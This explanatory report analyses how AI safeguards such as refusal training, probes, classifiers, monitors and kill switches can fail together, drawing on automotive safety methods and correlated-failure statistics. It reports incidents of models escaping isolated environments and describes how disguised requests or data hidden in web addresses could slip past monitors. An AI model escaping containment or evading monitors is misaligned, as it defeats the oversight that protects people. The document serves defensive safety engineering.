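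Once somebody decides to stop a job, a system called Control Room carries out the order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. Every request for model output carries a job number, and the servers running the model check whether that job still has permission to continue. The delay occurs because the servers store recent permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

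These limits mainly govern OpenAI's internal training and testing. The August rules covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which models of a certain capability used tools, plus all tool use by Astra, a more capable model then still in development. Control Room covers research systems, while customer servers have their own way to take a model down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. In customer products that support it, monitoring can pause a conversation, but NDTV Profit notes that flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers.

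Suppose an agent makes one tool call every five seconds. A tool call is a single use of outside software, such as opening a file or sending an email.

| Delay | Length | Tool calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's maximum after a stop order | 35 seconds | 7 |
| Typical time for an alert to reach staff | 15 minutes | 180 |
| Limit for ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 360 |
| Both of the August limits, plus Control Room | About 61 minutes | 727 |

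Deciding takes far longer than stopping, so cutting the 35-second stopping time to zero would prevent only seven of the 727 calls.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a slower response in a real case from September 2026. A model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. After confusion about whether to stop it, staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later. At one call every five seconds, an agent could make 1,800 calls in that time.

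How quickly a safeguard must act depends on how quickly an agent can do damage. OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July's Hugging Face incident through its improved system, which raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. NDTV Profit reports that this was more than 30 hours before the real breach. The replay is a favourable test, because OpenAI improved the system after it knew about the incident. A 30-minute delay would have been short enough in July because the agents needed more than a day to do their damage, but it would be too long for another agent that might need only five seconds.

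### Working back from the first irreversible action

For an agent, the useful deadline for a safeguard is the first action that nobody can undo. An agent can make 360 calls to read public web pages without causing a problem, but it can email a customer list to a stranger in one call. In an ordinary chat, the irreversible step is showing the text to the user, which is why holding the text until the safeguard has checked it works so well.

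Let *T* be the shortest time from the start of the trouble to the first irreversible action. The safeguards are quick enough if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < *T*.

In the previous section's example, an agent moves a shop's orders to a new database. If the agent malfunctions while it has permission to delete the old database, it could do so in its next call, so *T* is five seconds, and even the 35-second halt is too slow. The developers' plan is for the agent to spend 40 minutes copying records before it deletes the old database, but *T* can't be based on that schedule because it describes what the agent does when nothing is wrong.

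The developers could hold the deletion call until a check has finished, withhold permission to delete anything until the copying is complete, or lengthen *T* by having the database keep deleted records for 24 hours. With 24 hours, a chain of alerts and decisions that takes 61 minutes would fit easily, as long as the agent could not also erase the retained records.

Software developers can often make an action reversible, which may be easier than building a faster monitor. This is an advantage over driving, where a car can gain time by slowing down or leaving a larger gap but can't undo a crash.

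It does not work for every action. Keeping deleted records for a day would not help if the agent sent customers' addresses to an outside server, because nobody could recall them. Developers need to list the irreversible actions separately (sending data out, making payments, publishing, deleting without a backup) and find the shortest *T* for each. Where *T* is only one call, the check has to run before that call.

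A two-second check before every call would add 12 minutes over 360 calls. If only seven of those calls are irreversible, checking just those seven adds 14 seconds, and a monitor can review the rest afterwards. Developers still have to consider combinations of calls. Reading a customer file and opening a web page may each be harmless, but an agent that does both can send out data from the file by hiding it in the address of the page it requests.

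Stopping the model may also not stop processes it has already started. CIOL notes that under Control Room a research process may continue running after it loses access to the model. If an agent has launched a script that deletes files one by one, the script could carry on without further instructions. The stopping time should therefore be counted until the last effect ends, which may require shutting down the script and cancelling its access to the files.

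Developers can measure the total by triggering a false alert during a harmless task and timing how long the task takes to stop. They should repeat this at night and at weekends. If one drill takes 90 minutes because nobody answered the page, 90 minutes is the figure to compare with *T*.

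## Finding what the safeguards have in common

Starting a fallback quickly doesn't help if the event that made it necessary also disabled it. Car engineers use dependent-failure analysis, a method in ISO 26262, to check whether a single event or cause can defeat parts that should be independent (exida, *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*).

According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs*, part B is free of interference from part A if no failure of A can make B fail. The two are independent only if neither interferes with the other and their failures have no root cause in common. Engineers therefore look for both common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail. For example, one computer could short-circuit and disable the other's power supply.

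### The procedure

1. List the parts, and choose the pairs that the safety argument treats as separate. Embitel's *How Important is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* suggests looking at redundant parts and at any single piece of software that performs several functions. Engineers should write down why they chose each pair.
2. For each pair, list everything the two parts share, such as a power supply, a software library, a supplier or a location.
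3. For each shared item, ask what single event would disable both parts. Then ask whether either part's failure could disable the other. Embitel's worksheet has one tab for common causes and another for cascades.
4. Remove the link, or stop claiming that the parts are independent.

The number of pairs to check grows quickly, because *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five parts make 10 pairs and 20 make 190, so engineers need to judge which pairs matter.

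*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that should detect a failure in its steering control and then brake to a safe stop. Steering and braking may share a power supply, and both act on the road through the same four tyres. Engineers can add a second power supply, but they can't remove the shared dependence on the tyres, so they can't count on braking as an independent remedy when the car has lost its steering on ice.

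Two factors can also depend on each other without sharing hardware. According to the same framework, a car's ability to track another vehicle is statistically dependent on the injuries a collision would cause, which raises the overall risk. Motorcycles are a plausible reason, since they are small targets and their riders have little protection. Language models may have a similar problem if the people best at disguising a harmful request are also the most able to use the answer.

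### Splitting one requirement between two parts

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. A requirement with no ASIL grade needs only ordinary quality management (QM). Because rigorous development is expensive, the standard lets engineers split a demanding requirement between two parts and develop each part to a lower level.

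*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts add up to the original level. D can become C plus A, or B plus B. C can become B plus A, and B can become A plus A. Or one part can keep the full level while the other gets QM. Engineers may want this when a part is too complex or costly to develop to the higher level, or when its makers did not follow ISO 26262 at all.

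*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives two conditions for splitting a requirement. Each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if engineers cannot assign the two resulting requirements to sufficiently independent parts, both keep the original level and the split saves no work.

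The lower levels are acceptable only because both parts would have to fail before anyone was hurt. If one event can break both, the car may be less safe than before, because the engineers have replaced one thoroughly checked part with two less thoroughly checked ones.

Language models have no ASIL grades, but developers can make the same kind of split informally. If they accept a mediocre classifier because they expect refusal training to catch the rest, they have split a requirement between two safeguards, and both conditions apply. Fable 5's classifiers focus on a few scientific and technical subjects, so they can't be relied on alone to stop a request for help with pension fraud. The split therefore fails the first condition for that request, and refusal training has to be good enough without the classifiers.

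The method also needs adapting for language models. Part 9 of the standard (ISO, 2018) covers malfunctions but not how well a system performs when nothing is broken. A classifier that misses an oddly worded request may be working exactly as its developers built it. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending the analysis to technological shortcomings in the chain from sensors to driving decisions. The extended version suits language models much better because it can account for safeguards that fail without a malfunction.

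### What different sensors protect against

Using physically different sensors in a car is valuable, but it protects against fewer faults than one might expect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on faults in all three sensors and sorts them by origin. The last column below is a rough judgement based on the paper's discussion.

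| Origin of the fault | Example | Does a different sensor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A lidar's laser weakens with age | Usually, because the other sensors have different components |
| Environment | Direct sunlight blinds a camera | Often; radar still measures distance, but rain, snow and mud can affect all three |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts a sensor's mounting | Not reliably; each sensor still appears healthy |
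| Software | A sensor sends its data late | Not reliably; the data is wrong before the car combines it |
| Combination | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses | Not reliably; the result may look like ordinary clutter |

A calibration error is a mistake in the car's record of where a sensor is pointing. If a camera is out by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side, which could place a pedestrian on the kerb instead of in the lane. Radar might give the correct position, but the car then has two plausible positions and no obvious reason to prefer either. Giving more weight to one sensor doesn't correct the angle. Gradual drift is particularly hard to notice because the sensors keep running while their readings slowly diverge.

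Late data causes a similar problem. Possenti and colleagues published a set of programs that add artificial faults to recorded sensor data. The programs can delay camera and lidar data by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds and radar data by 0.25 to 2 seconds. At 20 m/s, a car with radar data two seconds old would place a stationary lorry 40 metres farther away than it is, an error equal to the entire margin in the earlier braking example.

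These results show how redundancy could fail, but not how often it does. The programs handle each sensor's data separately and add at most one fault to a frame. The researchers have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, and they built their combined faults from single faults. It would be useful to know which combinations occur on real roads.

Counting sensors is therefore a poor way to judge redundancy. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) recommend judging it by the capabilities it preserves and the failures it covers. They also check coverage by direction, since a car may detect obstacles elsewhere but not in one area beside it.

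Two different kinds of sensor can still leave a gap if the backup is unreliable where the main sensor can't see. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from tests of an experimental self-driving golf cart. The cart had a camera and a lidar, and the lidar served partly as a safety monitor for the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. The problem had not appeared in a purely virtual simulation.

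Developers of language models can apply the same test. If a classifier exists to catch what refusal training misses, they should try it on harmful requests that got past refusal training. A high score on harmful requests in general could come entirely from easy ones that the model would have declined anyway.

### How an independent brake was switched off in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

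Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for the arrangement. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to choose between commands if both systems tried to brake.

Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Its results can be set beside the record of the crash:

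| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Volvo's system, in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 2.5 | | Warns the driver |
| 1.4 | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision, but holds back from braking for one second | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |

The simulated Volvo avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h), compared with 39 mph (63 km/h) in the real crash. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

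Volvo's braking would have started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. The larger difference was that Uber's designers had programmed their system to then wait one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over, and not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection, and that Uber had removed another by cutting the operators in each car from two to one.

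Dependent-failure analysis would have identified the shared frequencies and the shared brake module. Uber responded to both by disabling Volvo's systems, when it would have been better to remove the dependencies. The conflict was evidently fixable, because after the crash Uber changed its radar's frequency and left Volvo's systems running. The analysis might also have exposed a less obvious dependency on the one person watching the road, who was nearly the only safeguard left with Volvo's automatic braking off, the second operator gone and Uber's system waiting for a human response.

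Safeguards for language models can conflict too. Suppose a company adds a new monitor alongside an older one, and staff start getting two alerts for the same incident. Someone will reasonably want to turn off the older monitor. The company should first run both on the same past incidents and list those that only the older one caught. If there are any, merging the duplicate alerts is safer than removing the older monitor.

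### What a probe shares with the model it guards

A probe is an unusually clear example of a safeguard that shares a part with the model it protects, because its only input is the activations that the model already computes.

The saving is large. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, compared probes with separate classifiers for detecting requests about biological weapons. Their best cheap probe scored each token and took a moving average, so that a short dangerous passage would not disappear in a long harmless document. It performed better than a separate classifier that cost about 2% as much to run as the main model, though not as well as one that cost 9%. The probe itself added roughly 0.1%. (These costs are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.)

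They also retrained only the last layer of the main model as a detector and reused the earlier layers. This added about 4% to the computation and performed as well as a separate classifier that added 25%.

A cheap detector can also decide which requests an expensive one should check. If the cheap detector costs *C*₁ per request, the expensive one costs *C*₂, and a fraction *f* of harmless requests goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

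*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂.

If the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, the second stage uses as much compute as the main model, and *f* = 5%, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the main model's compute. Checking everything with the second stage would use 100%.

But in this arrangement the second detector receives only the requests that the probe flags, so the pair misses every harmful request that the probe misses. This is a cascade in the sense of ISO 26262. The second detector only reduces false alarms. Fable 5's cyber safeguards had a similar order, so counting the probe and the larger classifier as two chances to catch a harmful request would overestimate the protection.

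Sharing the model's computation may create a further risk, because a disguise that leads the model to treat a harmful request as harmless makes it more likely to answer and may also make the numbers that reach the probe resemble those from a harmless request. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this. They used prompts from attackers who had targeted other models and did not know about the probes. The researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack because they are part of the system being attacked.

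Shared computation also has an advantage. A small separate classifier may be unable to read an encoded request that the larger model can decipher. A probe has access to whatever the larger model has worked out, and it may detect danger even when the model goes on to answer. Whether this advantage outweighs the risk probably depends on the kind of request, and each kind would have to be tested to find out.

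### Do related models make the same mistakes?

Replacing the probe with a separate model removes one link, but two separate models may still have learned the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

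Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying a monitor from another developer may therefore provide less independence than expected, because the most capable monitors may be the most likely to share the main model's mistakes.

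The 60% figure does not apply to safeguards, however. A classifier can only allow or block a request, so two classifiers that are both wrong about a request always agree. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same request.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to this. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In simplified form,

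similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. This similarity equals the failure correlation φ when two equally accurate models answer yes-or-no questions.

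Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself. A monitor might have the same bias when it reviews a related model's work, though judging an answer's quality is a different task from spotting a harmful answer. Both studies used ordinary test questions and models that are now well behind the best, so their figures are weak evidence of how today's safeguards perform on harmful requests.

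A shared base model can also allow traits to pass between models during training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything related to the trait and trained a second model on the remaining sequences, and it became fonder of owls too. A tendency towards harmful behaviour could pass between models in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different bases.

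Developers often use one model to write the training examples for another. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, trained their detectors on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models. Filtering such data may not remove everything a classifier could inherit from a model with the same base. *Subliminal Learning* shows this for a liking for owls, but it doesn't establish that blind spots for certain harmful requests pass from model to model in the same way.

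Without running an experiment, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven ways such techniques can fail, and examined how far the failures overlap. Their analysis resembles the second and third steps of dependent-failure analysis, applied to research strategies instead of parts. It can show which techniques appear to share a weakness, but not how often that weakness would defeat two of them together.

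There is therefore fairly strong reason to suspect that safeguards with shared parts will fail together, but little evidence from safeguards themselves. One small result even points the other way, from two detectors that belonged to the same model family and had the same training data. Cunningham and colleagues found that using a low-compute detector followed by a high-compute one sometimes worked slightly better than using the high-compute one alone. They think this was because the two made different errors, so the first stage removed many of the second's false alarms but few of its correct detections. A shared part is a reason to measure how often two safeguards fail together, but it does not prove that they will.

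### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that can use software tools, and the chatbot has five safeguards. The main model has had refusal training. A probe scores every exchange, and a classifier checks the ones it flags. Each night, a monitor from another developer reads the day's conversations. Finally, a permission rule, which is an ordinary program, lets only verified accounts use a tool that scans computer networks for weaknesses.

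The first two steps of the procedure produce a table like this:

| | Refusal training | Probe | Classifier | Monitor | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Main model | Main model | Smaller model, same family | Another developer's model | None |
| Training data | Prompt set A and other data | Prompt set A | Prompt set A | Unknown to the company | None |
| Written policy | Company policy | Company policy | Company policy | Company policy, in its instructions | A list of accounts and tools |
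| Input seen | Whole conversation | Main model's internal activity | Only what the probe flags | Stored text of every conversation | Account and tool name |
| Hosting | Main servers | Main servers | Separate servers | The other developer's servers | Login server |
| Updates | Each model release | Each model release | Monthly | Whenever the other developer chooses | By hand |
| Vendor | The company | The company | The company | The other developer | The company |

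One link between safeguards can matter more than all the others, so the number of matching entries is a misleading score. The probe and the classifier run on different servers and are updated on different schedules, but neither difference helps the classifier catch a request that the probe never passes to it.

The third step asks what single event would defeat several safeguards, and the fourth decides what to do about it:

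| Single event | Safeguards it could defeat | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The company policy omits a new kind of fraud | Refusal training, probe, classifier, monitor | Have a separate team write the monitor's instructions, starting from known harms |
| Prompt set A contains nothing in Swahili | Refusal training, probe, classifier | Add examples, and test each safeguard in languages that the set lacks |
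| The probe misses a request | Probe, classifier | Run the classifier on everything in the most dangerous subjects; elsewhere, count the pair as one safeguard |
| A release changes the main model's internal activity | Probe, and through it the classifier | Retrain and test the probe before each release |
| Both developers trained on much the same public text | Refusal training, probe, classifier, monitor | The company cannot remove this link, so it should measure joint misses |
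| Someone steals an administrator's password | Possibly all five | Require two people to approve any change that weakens a safeguard |
| The main servers fail | Refusal training, probe | None needed, because the main model cannot answer either |

The shared hosting in the last row is harmless, but giving the probe its own server would be dangerous, because the main model could keep answering after the probe had stopped. Sharing a server with the model can therefore be an advantage for a safeguard, provided that both really do stop together.

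The written policy is the easiest link to overlook because it is a document rather than equipment. Four of the five safeguards depend on it, including the monitor that the company bought from an outside vendor partly for independence. Changing the monitor's instructions would cost far less than changing its model and would probably help more with gaps in the policy.

The permission rule has the least in common with the other safeguards. It has no base model, was not trained on prompt set A, and no prompt can change what it allows. But it controls only one tool. If someone asks the chatbot to write a fraudulent letter, the permission rule has no effect, and the company is relying on the other safeguards, which all follow the same policy.

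For each of the ten pairs, the company can then record either a test result or a statement that it does not claim the two safeguards are independent. It should record the probe and the classifier as one safeguard in two stages, at least until the classifier receives requests that the probe has cleared.

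## Calculating what a second safeguard adds

The number of harmful requests that get past two safeguards depends on each safeguard's miss rate and the correlation between their failures. A list of shared parts shows only where the two might fail together.

### The joint miss rate

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates. If the misses are unrelated, the joint miss rate is simply *p*₁*p*₂. If they are related, the joint rate differs from this product by an amount that statisticians call the covariance:

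covariance = joint miss rate − *p*₁*p*₂.

The correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests. The square root is then √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09. If the misses are uncorrelated (φ = 0), the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. If φ = 0.4, it is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

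| φ | Harmful requests that both miss | Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The last column is probably the most useful for a reviewer. A classifier that catches 90% of all harmful requests may catch only 54% of those that refusal training lets through.

φ can mislead when the two miss rates are very different. If one safeguard misses 10% of requests and the other misses 1%, φ cannot exceed about 0.3, even if the first misses every request that the second does. A φ of 0.3 would then mean that adding the weaker safeguard to the stronger one achieves nothing. It is safer to report the joint miss rate as well.

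### Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

Having two teams work separately does not guarantee that φ will be close to zero. Software engineers studied this issue in the 1980s because some of them hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that the assumption fails whenever some cases are harder than others. Applied to safeguards, their model gives each harmful request a difficulty θ, the probability that a randomly chosen team's safeguard would miss it. Two teams that work independently both miss that request with probability θ². Averaged over all requests,

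joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

A variance is never negative, so on average the joint miss rate is at least as high as the product of the two miss rates. The joint rate equals the product only if every request is equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy, and each safeguard misses them with probability 0.02. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they closely resemble ordinary research, and each safeguard misses them with probability 0.82. The average miss rate is

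0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10,

but the joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068.

In this example, both safeguards fail 6.8% of the time instead of 1%, which corresponds to φ = 0.64. They share no code, training data or staff, and fail together only because they face the same requests.

A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate only to 5.5%. Halving both existing safeguards' miss rate on the hard requests, from 0.82 to 0.41, would reduce it to 1.7%. When difficulty varies this much, improving safeguards on the hard requests lowers the joint miss rate far more than adding another general-purpose safeguard.

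#### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

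Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as unrelated failures would have produced. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently with very high confidence.

Advocates of the voting method, including Algirdas Avižienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the experiment was a poor test of the method because students had written a small program without a strict industrial process. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had not claimed that using several versions was useless. In their own data, groups of three versions that decided by majority failed about 19 times less often, on average, than a single version.

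The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence without checking, although the objection about students is reasonable and the exact numbers probably don't apply to professional software, let alone to classifiers. A later analysis of the faults also fits the difficulty model, because some programs with quite different mistakes in their code still tended to fail on the same inputs.

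#### Doing better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, let the two teams use deliberately different methods, so that a case could be hard for one and easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

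A covariance can be negative. Suppose again that each safeguard misses 82% of a hard tenth of requests and 2% of the rest, but that the hard tenths don't overlap. The joint miss rate is now

2 × 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0036,

or about 0.4%. This is better than the 1% that independence would give.

The model proves that this is possible, but not that any particular difference between two safeguards will achieve it. If a developer trains the second classifier on a different company's data, the same disguised requests may still be hard to catch. A more direct approach is to collect the requests that the first safeguard misses and build the second to catch them.

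### The beta factor

Hardware engineers often use a simpler model. The beta factor, β, is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause which also disables its twin. If each part fails with probability *p*, then

joint failure rate ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* = 10% and β = 0.4, the result is 4.4%, close to the 4.6% for φ = 0.4. The model is more informative when failures are rare. If *p* is one in a thousand and β is 5%, two parts fail together about one time in 20,000, compared with one in a million if they were independent. However reliable the parts are, adding a second one cuts failures by a factor of at most about 1/β, which is 20 here, and a third identical part adds very little.

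Even in driving, β is often a guess. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) divide failures in a similar way in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*. In their main comparison, they attribute 12.5% of the failures of complex parts to common causes. They took their values from preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group.

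The beta factor (β) suits events that stop several parts at once, such as a server failure that disables two classifiers. It is less suitable for misses, where nothing has broken but the requests are hard. Developers of language models could reasonably use β to plan for outages and φ to describe misses.

### Mobileye's argument for testing two channels separately

Car makers have a strong reason to want independence, because a sufficiently safe car fails too rarely for test driving to prove how safe it is. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in *N* hours takes about 3*N* hours of driving without a failure.

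Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, puts the human rate at one injury crash per 50,000 hours of driving and proposes a goal of one dangerous sensing failure per 10 million hours. Testing directly whether a system meets this goal would take about 30 million hours without a failure, and a major software update could require restarting the test.

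Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposes to avoid most of this work. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production car combines these two channels, each of which builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye says this lets it validate a channel with tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a system that merges the sensor data first would need hundreds of millions of hours for each update.

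In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time.

The arithmetic is short. As an article on MacSurfer describes it, Mobileye wants to show that each channel has a sensing error less than once every 30,000 hours. If the channels are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

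1/30,000 × 1/30,000 = 1/900,000,000,

so the car should go about a billion hours between joint failures. Weast makes the same calculation with 10,000 hours per channel and gets 100 million. (He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his own figure of 50,000 hours it is 2,000 times.)

The article objects that the two channels may not fail independently. The joint-miss formula shows how much depends on this. With *p* = 1/30,000 for each channel in any given hour:

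| φ | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 225 million hours |
| 0.001 | 29 million hours |
| 0.01 | 3 million hours |
| 0.24 | 125,000 hours |
| 0.6 | 50,000 hours |

A correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most research, makes joint failures 300 times more frequent here. When failures are rare, the simple multiplication is a good approximation only if φ is roughly as small as *p*.

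Testing each channel for tens of thousands of hours can't show which row of the table is right. Suppose Mobileye ran both channels together for 90,000 hours and they never failed at the same time. By the rule above, this would show only that joint failures happen less than once every 30,000 hours, the same figure as for one channel. The remaining factor of 30,000 comes entirely from assuming the channels fail independently.

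There are good physical reasons to expect a low correlation. For instance, fog can affect both a camera and a lidar, but the camera may miss an object while the lidar reports one that isn't there. A car with two complete channels can also keep driving if one breaks, a benefit that doesn't depend on the multiplication. Waymo instead combines its sensor types. According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Dolgov, the chief executive, says that they are "not backups to each other" and that the car sees much better with them combined. Mobileye's testing argument would not apply to such a system.

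### How often do perception networks fail together?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, examined the arithmetic and the assumption behind it. They first estimated how many labelled camera images a company would need to show that a perception system is clearly safer than a human driver. The figures below use their most favourable assumptions, including one image for every 10 metres of driving.

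| What the company tests | Images needed |
|---|---|
| The whole system directly | 1.5 trillion |
| Two independent subsystems | 52 million |
| Three independent subsystems | 1.5 million |
| Two subsystems with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |

Labelling 1.5 trillion images would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. If the redundant systems failed independently, the task would be almost affordable. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that a company would need about as much data to prove that the correlation is low enough as to test the whole system directly. Redundancy therefore doesn't remove the need for data unless the company has another good reason to believe that the failures are independent.

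They then measured the correlation between the errors of small image-recognition networks, where an error meant putting an image in the wrong category. The images came from two public collections. They took handwritten letters from EMNIST and photographs of animals and machines, in ten categories, from CIFAR10. They trained pairs of networks with the same or different training data, architecture (the arrangement of layers) and method of choosing starting values.

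| Pair of networks | Error correlation, letters | Error correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Different training data | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Varying the architecture or starting values made almost no difference. Separate training data helped, but the networks' errors were still far from independent. On the letters, two networks trained on separate data were each wrong about 10% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so both were wrong about 6.5% of the time, compared with about 1% if the errors had been independent.

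The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident, so the few errors there were nearly always shared. Some of these images may have had the wrong label. The correlation fell to roughly 0.25 to 0.45 for the least certain images. If the same is true of safeguards, a developer can't dismiss the risk that both safeguards missed the same problem just because both gave confident answers.

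The researchers also tried to reduce the correlation by penalising each network during training for repeating the other's mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A milder penalty left the correlation at around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%.

In the last experiment, five networks classified three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle, to roughly imitate different sensors. The average correlation was much lower, at about 0.24. At least one of the five was right 97% of the time, though individually they were right only 70% to 82% of the time.

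This favours giving safeguards different inputs, which developers may find easier than giving them different architectures. One classifier could receive the conversation while another receives only an agent's actions.

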